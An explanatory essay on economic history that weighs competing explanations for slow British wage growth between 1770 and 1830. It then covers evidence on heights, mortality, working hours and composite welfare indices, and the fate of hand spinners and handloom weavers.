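The population grew by about 0.36% a year between 1700 and 1770, and by 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820. Crafts cites models of the earlier economy in which wages could hold steady only if population grew by a little under 0.5% a year. By 1820 there were about 35% more people than that rate would have produced. In one of these models, each 1% of extra population lowered wages by about 0.7%, so in earlier times wages would have fallen by a quarter:

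0.7 × 35% ≈ 25%

This multiplication overstates the effect of such a large change. Compounding gives 1.35^(−0.7) = 0.81, a fall of 19%. Real wages instead rose by 12% between 1770 and 1820, which is why *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021) suggests that slow wage growth may have been a good outcome.

The mechanism is the Malthusian one that probably limited the gains from early farming. In the model of Bouscasse and colleagues, wages depend on population as follows:

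wage = constant × population^(−α/(1 − β))

Here α measures the importance of land in production, and β that of capital. They estimate that α was 0.54 and β was 0.23 before 1760, so the exponent is −0.70, the same strength that Crafts used. England's population rose from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. With that exponent, this growth alone would have cut wages by more than half.

Coal weakened the link between population growth and lower wages. An economy that runs on horses, human muscle and firewood needs land for fodder, food and trees. Coal needed very little land, and the energy it supplied in England and Wales rose from 141 petajoules in 1750 to 1,689 in 1850. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that by 1860 α had fallen to 0.29 and β had risen to 0.35, which gives an exponent of −0.45 on population. A 10% larger population would then have reduced wages by about 4%, compared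 with more than 6% a century earlier.

Population pressure cannot explain the recovery by itself, because the workforce grew by 1.3% a year both before and after 1830. Allen makes the same point about the years after 1860, when population grew as fast as in the first half of the century but wages kept up with output.

Population growth is also a better explanation of why wages and output per worker both grew slowly than of why wages fell behind. Crowding makes the average worker less productive, but in the model of Bouscasse and colleagues it leaves labour's share unchanged. Crowding should also raise rents relative to wages. Rents did grow much faster than product wages between 1800 and 1830, but between 1770 and 1800, when population was already growing fast, rents fell slightly and wages rose slightly.

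### War and the price of food

Britain was at war with France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815, and several bad harvests in that time made bread very expensive. In 1815 Parliament tightened the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain, and did not repeal them until 1846. Around 1830, working-class families spent about 65% of their budgets on food, including 30% on bread and flour. A 10% rise in the price of bread and flour would therefore have reduced their purchasing power by about 3%.

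War may also have made capital scarcer. Williamson (1984), in *Why Was British Growth So Slow During the Industrial Revolution?*, attributes low investment to the government's enormous war debts. People who bought government bonds had less money to lend to a mill or a canal company. Interest rates are a poor test of this because the law limited what lenders could charge. Temin and Voth (2005), in *Credit Rationing and Crowding out during the Industrial Revolution*, instead examined how much Hoare's, a London bank, lent between 1702 and 1862. They found that government borrowing reduced private lending, especially in wartime.

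Evidence from a single London bank can't show how much investment the whole country lost. Critics of Williamson's argument also point out that the economy was open and may have had idle workers, so government borrowing did not necessarily reduce investment in industry by an equal amount.

If war had been the main cause of slow wage growth, wages should have recovered soon after 1815, but the real consumption wage was only 4% higher in 1830 than in 1810. In Crafts's data, the cost of living rose by about 12% relative to the price of British output between 1790 and 1810, which could well reflect wartime food prices. It rose by another 9% by 1830, after fifteen years of peace, and cheaper cotton exports are a more likely reason for this later rise.

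The Corn Laws lasted longer, but their effect on wages was probably small. *The Economic Consequences of Sir Robert Peel* (Irwin and Chepeliev, 2020) models eighteen sectors of the British economy in 1841 and estimates that removing a 28% tariff on grain would have raised real wages by only about 1%. Imports made up just 10–15% of the grain Britain consumed, and extra British demand would have raised the foreign price by 6–9%. The average price of grain in Britain would therefore have fallen by only 4–5%.

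Earlier models gave larger effects. In Williamson's 1990 model, unskilled wages rose by 12% and skilled wages by 2%, but the model treated world grain prices as fixed, and Irwin and Chepeliev think its linear structure exaggerates the effects of policy. Kevin O'Rourke found a rise of 3–6%, although he modelled a fall in the price of grain rather than the removal of a tariff. The price of British wheat rose by 37% between 1845 and 1847, probably because of the potato famine, so the historical record can't show which estimate is right. Wages grew after repeal, but not noticeably faster than their existing trend.

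Even a gain of 12% from repealing the Corn Laws could not have started the recovery, because real wages had already risen by 11% in the 1830s, while the laws were still in force. In Irwin and Chepeliev's model, repeal raised the welfare of the poorest 90% by 0.3–0.6% and lowered that of the richest 10% by 1.4%.

Allen suggests that the Corn Laws may have been incidental, since his model fits the history without them. This argument is weak because he calibrated the model to British income shares and output, so its parameters may already include some of the effects of the Corn Laws and Britain's wars.

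### Slow productivity growth

Crafts thinks wages grew slowly mainly because there was little extra output to pay for higher ones. Even a famous invention like the steam engine could have little effect on output because it was still a small part of the economy. In 1830, Britain's steam engines had a combined power of about 165,000 horsepower, and the income from the capital invested in them was 0.4% of national income.

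That share limits how much steam could add to growth. If steam capital per worker grew by 5% a year, it would add 0.4% of 5%, or 0.02 percentage points, to annual growth in output per worker. Improvements in the engines count separately and are weighted by the value of steam power relative to GDP. This was 1.7%, so a 10% improvement would have raised output by 0.17%. Crafts estimates that such improvements added almost nothing before 1830.

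Engineers didn't understand the science of steam well, and the price of steam power fell only gradually before 1850. High-pressure engines, which burned less coal and suited ships and railways as well as factories, came into wide use only in the second half of the century.

Between 1830 and 1850, steam's contribution to growth in output per worker rose to 0.20 percentage points a year, less than a fifth of the total growth of about 1.07% a year. Its contribution peaked only after 1850, a generation after wages had begun to rise, so steam contributed to the recovery but didn't start it.

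This explanation doesn't account for wages growing more slowly than output. Even slow growth could have raised wages more than it did. The explanation also depends on which productivity figures are right. Allen estimates that total factor productivity grew by 0.69% a year between 1800 and 1830, up from 0.19% before 1800. In Crafts's estimates, which use the newer GDP data, the growth rate barely changes.

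The two accounts conflict most directly over whether there was a burst of productivity growth after 1800. In Allen's model, this burst makes capital scarce. If it didn't happen, most of the downward pressure on wages disappears.

### Why wages rose after 1830

The other explanations are easier to combine, though they make different predictions. Rapid population growth and slow productivity growth are compatible explanations because wages depend on which is faster. War debt could have made capital scarcer, and duties on grain made the country more dependent on its own land just as its population was growing quickly.

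| Explanation | What should end the slow growth | What happens to labour's share | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce capital, with low elasticity | Capital catches up with productivity | Falls, then stabilises or recovers | Capital per worker grew faster after 1830, but most estimates show no large fall in the share |
| Population | Fewer extra people, or less need for land | Little change | The workforce kept growing as fast, but coal made land less important |
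| War and the Corn Laws | Peace in 1815 or repeal in 1846 | Falls slightly as landowners gain | Wages took off between the two dates |
| Slow productivity | Faster productivity growth | Little change | Productivity growth rose after 1830 |

One can also split growth in the real consumption wage into growth in output per worker, labour's share of income, and the price of output relative to the cost of living. The figures below, in per cent a year, come from Crafts's growth rates.

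| | 1800–1830 | 1830–1860 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 0.31 | 0.92 | +0.61 |
| Labour's share | 0.28 | 0.07 | −0.21 |
| Price of output relative to cost of living | −0.44 | 0.02 | +0.46 |
| Real consumption wage | 0.15 | 1.01 | +0.86 |

Faster growth in output per worker made the largest difference. Crafts's data on inputs suggest that a little over half of this acceleration came from capital per worker and most of the rest from productivity. The two contributions are hard to separate because new technology creates opportunities for investment. The railways of the 1840s, for example, were both a new technology and an enormous building project.

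Prices mattered almost as much. Before 1830, the cost of living rose relative to the price of what Britain produced, which cancelled most of the gains workers would otherwise have made. After 1830, the two moved together. The Corn Laws remained in force for more than half of the later period, so their repeal can explain only part of this change.

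## Heights, deaths and working hours in industrial Britain

In the wage series that Allen and Crafts share, a year's pay bought about 49% more in 1850 than in 1770. Workers' welfare also depended on their health, how long they lived and how many hours they worked for that pay. Historians have found signs that each of these worsened, or stopped improving, for part of the period, though the best-known evidence, on height, is the least secure.

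### Soldiers, convicts and charity boys

The army measured its recruits, partly to keep out short men and partly to help it recognise deserters. Prisons measured convicts. The Marine Society, a London charity that sent poor boys to sea, measured the boys it took in, and the military college at Sandhurst measured the sons of richer families.

In *Height, Health and History* (1990), Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory used the military and charity records to build the first long series of British heights. They found that average height rose among men born between the mid-eighteenth century and about the 1820s, then fell by a few centimetres among those born over the next three decades. The wage evidence shows almost the opposite pattern, with pay hardly growing before 1830 and growing quickly afterwards.

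Other researchers dated the decline differently. John Komlos (1993) reanalysed many of the same records and found heights falling among people born from the 1760s onwards. Francesco Cinnirella (2008) found a decline over most of the period from 1740 to 1865. Stephen Nicholas and Richard Steckel (1991), who studied convicts transported to Australia, found a decline among Englishmen born after about 1780. Each series has a decline, but a cause that began in the 1820s can't explain a decline in the 1770s.

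Some of the disagreement comes from the army's minimum height, which it lowered when it needed more men. For example, the minimum was 65 inches (165 cm) from 1879 to 1882 and 63 inches (160 cm) for the next six years. A lower limit brings in shorter recruits, so the average height of recruits falls even if the nation's doesn't. Historians therefore exclude the men near or below the limit and estimate the missing part of the distribution from the men above it, assuming that heights follow a bell curve. If the limit is close to the national average, they are estimating that average from the taller half of the population, and a small change in method can shift the estimate by as much as the trend they are trying to measure.

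Komlos (2007) estimated that rich boys were 22 cm taller than poor boys at age 16. Part of this gap was a difference in timing, because badly fed boys have their growth spurt later, so a poor boy of 16 had more growing left to do. Komlos also found that poor boys became shorter in the late eighteenth century and again in the 1830s and 1840s, while rich boys grew taller until the 1840s. But in his 1993 study he had judged some of the swings in poor boys' heights too abrupt to be real, and attributed them to changes in recruitment. The gap between rich and poor is harder to dismiss, and it is good evidence that London's poor children were hungry or ill. It doesn't show that industry was the cause, because they may have been just as short in 1700.

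### How recruits can shrink when the population does not

These records all cover people who ended up in an army, a prison or a charity, and the kind of person who did so could change over time. In *Sample-Selection Biases and the Industrialization Puzzle*, Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz (2017) argue that such changes may account for much of the apparent decline in height in Britain and the United States.

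They start from a man's choice between the army and civilian work. Taller men tend to have been healthier as children, which makes them more productive, and some jobs reward size directly. If civilian employers pay more for these qualities than the army does, the army will attract men who are shorter than average. When civilian wages rise and army pay doesn't, the taller men have the most to gain from staying out.

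Suppose a town has 1,000 young men, of whom 300 are 162 cm tall, 400 are 168 cm and 300 are 174 cm. Their average height is 168 cm in both years in the table.

| | Recruits when work is scarce | Recruits when wages are high |
|---|---|---|
| Short men (162 cm) | 36 | 30 |
| Middling men (168 cm) | 40 | 24 |
| Tall men (174 cm) | 24 | 6 |
| All recruits | 100 | 60 |
| Average height of recruits | 167.3 cm | 165.6 cm |

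A historian with only the army's books would find that men had become 1.7 cm shorter during a boom, although nobody in the town had shrunk. In general:

change in recruits' height = change in the population's height + change in the bias

The records give only the left-hand side. A constant bias would not distort the trend, but there is little reason to expect the bias to stay constant while the economy changes.

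Studying labourers alone, or reweighting the sample to have the right share of each occupation, doesn't help either. Reweighting would correct the sample if the army had simply taken too many labourers, but not if the labourers who enlisted were shorter than those who didn't, for reasons missing from the records.

The timing of the later decline fits this explanation fairly well, because men born between the 1820s and the 1850s enlisted mostly from the 1840s to the 1870s, when real wages were rising. The earlier decline fits less well, since wages barely rose between 1780 and 1810. However, the army grew so much during the French wars that the mix of recruits must have changed.

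Selection may also help to explain why Irish recruits were taller than English ones. Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda attributed the difference to the lack of other work in Ireland, which led men to enlist who would have found better jobs had they lived in England. Many later writers repeated the height finding without mentioning this alternative to the explanation based on potatoes and milk.

### Tests and replies

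Bodenhorn and colleagues devised a test for selection that needs no outside data. It compares men born in the same year who enlisted at different ages, after they had finished growing. If height has no bearing on when men enlist, those who join at 24 should be as tall on average as those who join at 28. But in the Union Army during the American Civil War, among men aged 23 to 30, later recruits were 1.3 to 2.5 cm shorter than earlier recruits born in the same year. Selection can therefore shift average height by as much as many of the declines that historians have tried to explain, and can do so within a few years, at least in wartime.

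Both British Army samples failed every version of the test, including a stricter one that allows for a constant height difference between, say, 20- and 21-year-old recruits. The Union Army results were more mixed on the stricter version and depended on how each soldier's age was calculated. The test detects selection but can't measure the resulting error in the height trend. Biases at different ages could even cancel out, though only by chance.

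The same researchers compared 169 samples from 101 studies of 40 countries. Many of these countries called up nearly all young men for a medical examination, so their records include men who would not have volunteered.

| Source of the heights | Samples in which average height fell by at least 1 cm in some decade |
|---|---|
| Conscripts | 20% |
| Volunteer soldiers | More than half |
| Students | More than half |
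| Prisoners | 70% |
| Others, such as slaves and passport applicants | A third |

Samples of volunteers were 37 percentage points more likely than samples of conscripts to show a decline in height, after allowing for each sample's size and length, and 45 points more likely after also allowing for region and period. Countries with conscription differed from Britain in other ways, so this doesn't prove that British conscripts would have shown no decline. Comparisons within one country are more convincing. The average height of students at the École Polytechnique in Paris fell in the 1820s and 1830s, while that of French conscripts kept rising. The Vietnam War had made the army less attractive by the time Americans born around 1950 could volunteer. Those who did were shorter than volunteers born earlier, but a random sample of Americans showed no such dip.

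Komlos has replied that the American decline in height appears in different groups, including free black people in Maryland, convicts in Georgia and students at Amherst College. This is weaker evidence than random samples would provide, because people entered each group through somebody's choice. The economist Ariel Zimran modelled the decision to enlist and found that selection mattered, but that correcting for it did not remove the decline among Union soldiers. Thomas Mroz, one of the critics, objects that Zimran's correction may fail if more than one hidden factor affects who enlists.

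Britain didn't introduce general conscription until 1916, so there is no comparable check for men born between 1770 and 1860. Bodenhorn and colleagues conclude that British heights may have fallen by less than the records suggest, or may even have risen. That seems right, although selection alone could explain a fall of several centimetres only if the mix of men enlisting changed drastically. In the invented town, the share of tall men who joined up had to drop from 8% to 2% to produce a fall of 1.7 cm. A real decline of about a centimetre is still plausible for people born in the second quarter of the nineteenth century, partly because more young children were dying then.

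### Life expectancy in the country and the towns

Life expectancy at birth in England rose by about five years between 1760 and 1800, then levelled off until its long modern rise began in the 1870s. Maw gives 41 years for 1826 and 40 for 1850.

Average life expectancy in a country can stay nearly flat while it rises almost everywhere, if people are moving to places where lives are shorter. Suppose a tenth of the population lives in large towns with a life expectancy of 30, and everyone else can expect 41 years. The national average is 39.9. If life expectancy then rises by two years in both places while the towns' share of the population grows to a quarter, the average rises only to 40.3. By 1851 more than half the people of England and Wales lived in settlements of at least 2,500.

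*Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50* (Davenport 2020) shows that towns had been far deadlier in the past. In the mid-eighteenth century, between 300 and 400 of every 1,000 babies born in London died within a year, compared with about 180 nationally. By 1850, even Liverpool and Manchester had infant death rates no higher than those of small market towns a century earlier. Smallpox inoculation and then vaccination explain part of the improvement, and changes in how mothers fed their babies probably helped. If Manchester had grown to its Victorian size in 1750, it would have needed a constant flow of migrants just to replace the people who died.

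Death rates in the towns between 1820 and 1850 are much less certain. The best long-run estimates come from parish registers, which historians use to link the baptisms, marriages and burials of individual families. Large towns are too difficult to study this way, and by this period many people belonged to churches that kept separate registers. The state began to register deaths only in 1837.

### The dispute over the 1830s and 1840s

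The most influential pessimistic account is Szreter and Mooney's *Urbanization, Mortality, and the Standard of Living Debate* (1998). It estimates that life expectancy in towns of more than 100,000 people averaged 29 or 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s, lower than in the 1820s.

| Place and date | Life expectancy at birth (years) |
|---|---|
| London, early and mid-eighteenth century | 18–22 |
| England and Wales, 1826 | 41 |
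| Towns of over 100,000, 1830s and 1840s | 29–30 |
| England and Wales, 1850 | 40 |

Simon Szreter offered a political explanation. Towns had also grown very quickly between 1780 and 1820 without becoming deadlier, so he reasoned that growth alone could not explain the later rise in death rates. He argued that after 1820 small employers and workers no longer shared political interests, and new industrial towns lacked the institutions to cope. Ratepayers resisted spending on infrastructure, and the authorities did too little about housing and vaccination. Infectious disease increased as a result, especially among children between three months and two years old.

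The estimates are based on very few places. The 1830s figure comes entirely from Glasgow's burial records, and the 1840s figure from life tables for Liverpool and Manchester. The fall in "large towns" between the 1820s and 1830s is therefore evidence only about Glasgow, though Szreter and Mooney also pointed to worse mortality in Carlisle and some industrial villages in the north.

Davenport looked at a wider range of British, European and American populations. She agrees that more young children died, but finds a smaller increase, concentrated at ages one to four, that lasted from about 1830 to 1870 and affected the countryside as well as the towns. Deaths from scarlet fever rose and fell over the same decades, apparently because the bacterium became more dangerous and then less so. A more virulent infection would explain why deaths also rose in villages, away from factories and the neglected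 drains of the towns.

Szreter and Mooney (2021), in *Scarlet fever and nineteenth‐century mortality trends*, called this evidence frail and inconclusive, and defended their emphasis on the politics of public health. They also objected that Davenport's method for estimating urban life expectancy differed from theirs. In *Nineteenth‐century mortality trends*, she repeated the estimates with their method and still found no dramatic drop. She added evidence that scarlet fever was already a major cause of child deaths in the late 1830s.

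Davenport's argument against a sudden urban collapse is the stronger one, because so much of the case for a collapse depends on Glasgow. Her claim that scarlet fever caused the rise in deaths is less certain, since the rise began before there were good national records of what people died of. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a more dangerous infection could have raised death rates everywhere while dirty water and crowding kept them far higher in Liverpool than in Dorset.

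Neither account relies much on falling wages, and over the longer run wages and life expectancy often moved in opposite directions. English life expectancy fell by seven or eight years between the late sixteenth and late seventeenth centuries, and it stayed low until about 1750, although real wages were comparatively high and the population hardly grew. The demographers E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield attributed the fall to trade and the growth of towns, which exposed more people to disease. Life expectancy rose in the late eighteenth century, when wages were nearly flat, and stalled after 1820 as wages began to improve.

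Migration contributed by moving people to places with higher death rates and by exposing some of them to infections they had never had. The size of the second effect depended on where they came from. A young man from a remote parish might catch smallpox for the first time in London, while one from a district that traded constantly with the city had probably survived it as a child.

If scarlet fever became more dangerous for reasons unrelated to the economy, that also complicates the height evidence. Repeated infection in early childhood can stunt growth, so children born between 1830 and 1860 may really have grown up shorter, even if industry was not the main reason.

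### Longer working years

The court testimony Voth studied dates from 1760 to 1830. Witnesses often mentioned what they had been doing at the time of a crime. A weaver might say, for example, that he was at his loom at seven on a Monday morning. Together, many such statements show when people started and stopped work and which days they took off. Voth found that the working year grew mainly because people worked more days. They gave up Saint Monday, the custom of taking Monday off, and observed fewer religious holidays.

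Gallardo-Albarrán (2022), in *Industrialization, health and human welfare*, uses Voth's work to estimate that working hours rose from roughly 2,500 to 3,200 a year between 1760 and 1850, with the rise over by about 1800. That is 28% more work, or 13 to 14 extra hours a week. Court witnesses weren't a random sample of workers either, but the increase is large, and the records of annual contracts that Humphries and Weisdorf collected also suggest that hours rose.

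If a labourer's yearly pay rises from 100 baskets of goods to 135 while his hours rise from 2,500 to 3,200, his pay per hour rises by only about 5%. How much better off he is depends on how much he valued the 700 hours of free time he lost.

| Value of an hour of free time | Cost of 700 hours (baskets) | Net gain (baskets) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | +35 |
| Half his old hourly pay | 14 | +21 |
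| His old hourly pay | 28 | +7 |
| One and a half times his old hourly pay | 42 | −7 |

The top row could describe a man who used to be idle because nobody would hire him. If workers could choose their hours, the bottom row would be ruled out, because they would have turned down the extra work. But a mill that ran six long days a week didn't let its workers choose five. A worker who had to accept those hours or lose the job could earn a third more and still prefer his old hours and pay.

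### Putting wages, health, hours and inequality together

When wages rise but life expectancy stalls and working hours lengthen, judging whether workers are better off overall requires weighing these changes against each other. In *Optimism or pessimism?*, Gallardo-Albarrán and de Jong (2021) did this by estimating the satisfaction an average worker could expect over a lifetime. They adapted a method that the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow designed for comparing modern countries.

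A simpler version, which leaves out working time, appears in a study of the Spanish textile town of Alcoy by Gallardo-Albarrán and García-Gómez (2021), *Growth or stagnation?*:

welfare = e × (u + log c − σ²/2)

Here e is life expectancy, and the expression in brackets is the value of one year of life. Average consumption, c, is in practice the real wage. The logarithm makes each percentage gain count equally, so an extra shilling does more for a poor person than for a rich one. The constant u is the value of being alive apart from consumption, and σ² measures inequality. The English version also subtracts a term for time spent at work.

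Inequality lowers welfare in this formula because a newborn doesn't know which income she will get. If two people have 10 baskets each and one loses 5 to the other, the average is still 10. But with logarithmic satisfaction, a fifty-fifty chance of 5 or 15 baskets is as good as a guaranteed 8.7.

The index then expresses every change as an equivalent change in consumption:

change in log welfare = v × (change in e ÷ earlier e) + change in log c − ½ × change in σ²

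The weight v is the value of a year of life at the end of the period, and it determines how much health counts. In Alcoy, v was about 1.34 for men. Their real wages rose by only 3% between 1860 and 1910, but their life expectancy rose from 26 to 35 years and inequality fell slightly. Welfare rose by two-thirds, almost entirely because they lived longer.

To set u, and therefore v, the two researchers used the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. If workers each accept an additional one in 10,000 risk of death for $600 a year, 10,000 of them receive $6 million for each expected death. Economists call this the value of a statistical life. Workers a century ago demanded much less, even relative to their incomes, so the researchers scaled the modern figure down for Alcoy to about 30 times output per head, compared with about 130 times in studies of the United States today. The scaling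 relies on data about American workers between 1940 and 1980, because no one has estimates for Spain. The method also raises a moral problem, since a man may accept little extra pay for a dangerous job because his family is hungry rather than because he cares little about living.

### Reconciling two sets of figures

Gallardo-Albarrán and de Jong find that English welfare rose by only 22% between 1760 and 1850, less than output per head. But according to a summary of the same study by AIER, an American free-market research institute, welfare grew faster than output per head between 1800 and 1850, by 39% compared with 32%.

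The two summaries agree once one allows for the different starting dates. If welfare rose by 39% after 1800 but by only 22% over the whole period, it must have fallen by about 12% before 1800:

1.22 ÷ 1.39 = 0.88

This matches the annual decline of about 0.3% that Gallardo-Albarrán reports for those forty years.

The growth in output per head has to be inferred. Gallardo-Albarrán and de Jong write that the rise in welfare was "20 percent less" than the rise in GDP per head. If they mean that the 22% rise in welfare was a fifth smaller, then output per head grew by 27.5% over the whole period. Since it grew by 32% after 1800, it must have fallen before then, but Gallardo-Albarrán says that it had improved slightly by 1800. If they mean 20 percentage points, output per head grew by 42% over the whole period and by about 8% before 1800, which is consistent with a slight improvement.

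| | 1760–1800 | 1800–1850 | 1760–1850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | −12% | +39% | +22% |
| Output per head | +8% | +32% | +42% |

Before 1800, longer lives roughly made up for a fall in real wages, but a longer working year and greater inequality reduced welfare. After 1800, working hours and inequality stayed high but stopped rising, life expectancy stopped improving, and higher wages produced most of the gain in welfare. Some of the rapid growth in welfare after 1800 was therefore a recovery from a low point, so comparing 1850 with 1800 gives a more favourable result than comparing it with 1760.

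### How the weights affect the result

The size of the gain also depends on how much one values a longer life and free time. The table shows the gain under different weights for a hypothetical country in which yearly pay rises by 25%, life expectancy rises from 35 to 40 years, the working year grows from 2,500 to 3,200 hours, and inequality doesn't change. A health weight of 1.34 means that a 1% longer life is worth about as much as 1.34% more consumption. A time weight of 1 means that working 1% more hours cancels a 1% rise in yearly pay.

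| Weight on health | Weight on working time | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +25% |
| 0.5 | 1 | +5% |
| 1.34 | 1 | +18% |
| 1.34 | 0.5 | +34% |
| 3 | 0.5 | +70% |

These rows use the same figures for wages, deaths and hours. An optimist and a pessimist could therefore accept the same historical evidence and still disagree about whether welfare hardly changed or rose by more than half.

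Researchers also have to choose what goes into the index. When the Alcoy study replaced life expectancy at birth with life expectancy at 15, the welfare gain fell by more than half, because most of the lives saved were those of small children. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, health and education but omits working time and inequality, shows English living standards improving both before and after 1800. AIER questions whether inequality belongs in the English index, since the wages in it are already those of people near the bottom.

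Welfare estimates can change considerably even between papers by the same researcher. Gallardo-Albarrán's earlier paper, *A composite perspective on British living standards during the Industrial Revolution* (2016), covered 1781 to 1851 and found that welfare gains came almost entirely from better health until the 1810s, and mostly from wages afterwards. It concluded that real wages typically understate the improvement. The later version starts two decades earlier and finds that welfare fell until 1800. Crafts had warned about this sensitivity in *Some dimensions of the 'quality of life' during the British industrial revolution* (1997), where he also argued that historians had given heights too much importance and that urban mortality was the worst feature of the period.

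The weights matter even more for people who moved to a large town than for the nation. Suppose a family leaves a village where life expectancy is 40 for a town where it is 30. With the health weight from Alcoy, their consumption would have to be 40% higher to make up for the shorter lives, and with a weight of 0.5, 13% higher. Clark puts the wage premium in towns at 25% at most, before rent, which is well below 40%. The typical migrant, though, was a young adult who had already survived the most dangerous years, and much of the extra mortality fell on children born after the move.

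## Hand spinners and handloom weavers

National averages for wages and life expectancy can improve while large occupations disappear, as hand spinning and handloom weaving did in Britain. Machines had replaced hand spinners, nearly all of them women and children, by the 1830s. Handloom weavers at first prospered because the machines made yarn cheap, but they later became some of the poorest workers in the country.

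### A winter income for women

Spinners twist loose fibres of wool, flax or cotton into yarn. Before factories, women did this at home on a wheel, were paid for each unit of output, and fitted the work around children and the harvest. Spinning mattered most in the months when farms had no other work for them. Benjamin Schneider (2026), in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, estimates that about 700,000 people, or 8% of the British population, were spinning in about 1770. The Financial Times' *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?* quotes him as saying that this was nearly one in six women and children. An earlier version of his research, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), put the share at up to 20%. Even on the lower estimate, spinning was probably the largest occupation outside farming.

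Machines then cut the labour needed to spin cotton by more than 99%. Spinning 100 pounds took over 50,000 hours in the early 1700s, 2,000 hours with the spinning mule of 1780 and 300 hours by about 1795, according to figures in Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*. Cotton spinners lost their work first, then wool and flax spinners, and the whole occupation vanished in little more than fifty years.

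Nobody collected national unemployment figures at the time, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources. The most useful are the reports of Arthur Young, who toured England around 1770 and described the work available in each place, and the replies of 1,563 parishes to a government survey on poor relief in 1834. Of those parishes, 34% had little or irregular work for women, and another 14% had none. Some places appear in both sources. Around 1770, women were spinning in more than 40% of these places, and only one was short of work for them. By 1834, none reported any spinning, and half reported little or irregular work.

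A count of parishes gives a village as much weight as a town. Demand for labour on grain farms was also falling in these years, so the machines did not cause all of the shortage. But respondents in several parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked about it, and it is hard to think of another change that could have removed so much winter work from so many counties.

### Why the new jobs did not reach the spinners

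*Stranded spinsters* (Humphries and Schneider, 2018) estimates that factory spinning in the 1790s paid about twice what hand spinners had typically earned during the century. Few of the women who needed work could take it, however. The first mills stood beside fast rivers, often in remote parts of Derbyshire and Lancashire, while the spinners lived all over the country, with large numbers in East Anglia and the West Country. Mill owners wanted many women and children but few men, so if a family moved for the work, the father might not find any. Many owners avoided this problem by taking orphans from the poorhouse. Later mills ran on steam and stood in towns, where men operated the big spinning mules.

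Factory spinning also provided far too few jobs for the displaced hand spinners. In 1851 it employed less than 1% of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Schneider concludes that about 7.5% of the population would have had to find other work.

Handloom weaving can't have absorbed most of the country's hand spinners. Spinning had occupied 700,000 people, the equivalent of more than 500,000 working full-time, but the number of cotton handloom weavers rose by only about 200,000 between 1780 and 1820. The new looms could have employed well under half of the spinners even if no one else had wanted the work, and many of the new weavers were men. Many historians have described a better outcome for the spinners. Acemoglu and Johnson quote an account from 1919 in which the growing trade soon absorbed anyone the spinning machines displaced, mainly as weavers, which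 may be true of Lancashire.

Wage averages miss most of this loss because they mainly follow men's pay. Suppose a labourer's wife had earned 20% of the family's income by spinning, and found nothing to replace it. If his real wage then rose by 14%, which is the national increase between 1770 and 1830 in the series Allen and Crafts use, the family's income fell by 9%:

0.80 × 1.14 = 0.91

With that rise in men's wages, any family that had relied on spinning for more than an eighth of its income ended up poorer.

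Humphries and Schneider point out that spinners' families came to depend on the husband's wage before husbands earned enough to support them. This makes it unlikely that spinners left paid work because they preferred to spend their time at home, as some scholars have argued women did. Many families needed poor relief, and spending on it rose sharply. Robert Allen disagrees with Humphries and Schneider about how well spinners had been paid, but he gives a similar account of what followed. He writes in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2017) that farm labourers' families who had once aspired to white bread and beef lived on potatoes and porridge after the women's earnings disappeared.

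### How cheap yarn made weavers rich

The spinning machines produced more yarn to be woven, which greatly increased demand for weavers. Most worked at home for a merchant who supplied the yarn and paid by the piece for the finished cloth. According to figures Crafts cites, their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, then fell back to 75 pence by 1830. Prices were higher in 1830 than in 1770, so the same pay bought less.

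The number of weavers followed a different path. These estimates come from Allen.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Share of cotton cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 37,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 1806 | 184,000 | Hundreds | 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 100,000 | 55% |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95% |
| 1850 | 43,000 | 249,627 | 97% |

Allen argues that the weavers' high pay led to the power loom that replaced them. A good handloom weaver averaged 65 picks (passes of the shuttle across the loom) a minute over the day. William Horrocks's power loom of 1802, the first to succeed commercially, made only 35. It could compete because factories ran for 12 to 14 hours a day and hired women, who earned less than handloom weavers. Another new machine prepared the yarn in advance, which allowed one worker with an assistant to run two looms.

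Allen then calculated how fast a power loom had to be to match the cost of weaving by hand. For a standard piece of cotton cloth, he compared the weavers' actual pay in 1800–1817 with what they would have earned if their pay had stayed at its pre-boom level of 70% of a building labourer's.

| | Actual pay | Pay without the boom |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a hand-woven piece (pence) | 300 | 245 |
| Speed at which a power loom breaks even (picks a minute) | 33 | About 70 |
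| When power looms reached that speed | About 1802 | About 1820 |

Without the boom, inventors would have faced nearly two more decades of costly improvements before they could sell cloth at a profit. Allen thinks they might never have completed them. The Irish linen industry offers some support for this view. Power looms could weave linen with small changes, but weavers in Ulster, where labour was cheap, still worked by hand in the 1840s. Manufacturers began to install power looms in the 1850s, after famine and emigration had pushed wages up. This is only one case, and linen also posed technical problems that slowed the adoption of power looms.

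### Falling pay before the power loom

Handloom weavers' weekly pay fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, a drop of 59%, yet power looms still wove only a tenth of the cloth by then. Piece rates for muslin in Bolton were already falling soon after 1800, when almost nobody used a power loom. These dates don't fit very well with the MIT Stone Center's claim that the spread of the power loom between 1800 and 1820 caused the collapse in weavers' wages.

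Overcrowding probably explains much of the early fall. Weaving was easy to learn and a loom cost little, so high pay kept attracting newcomers, and there were 30% more weavers in 1820 than in 1806. Cheap factory cloth would also have lowered the price of hand-woven cloth, but the effect must have been small while so little factory cloth was being made. After 1820 the power loom became the main cause. It prevented any recovery, and within 25 years it had replaced nearly all hand weaving.

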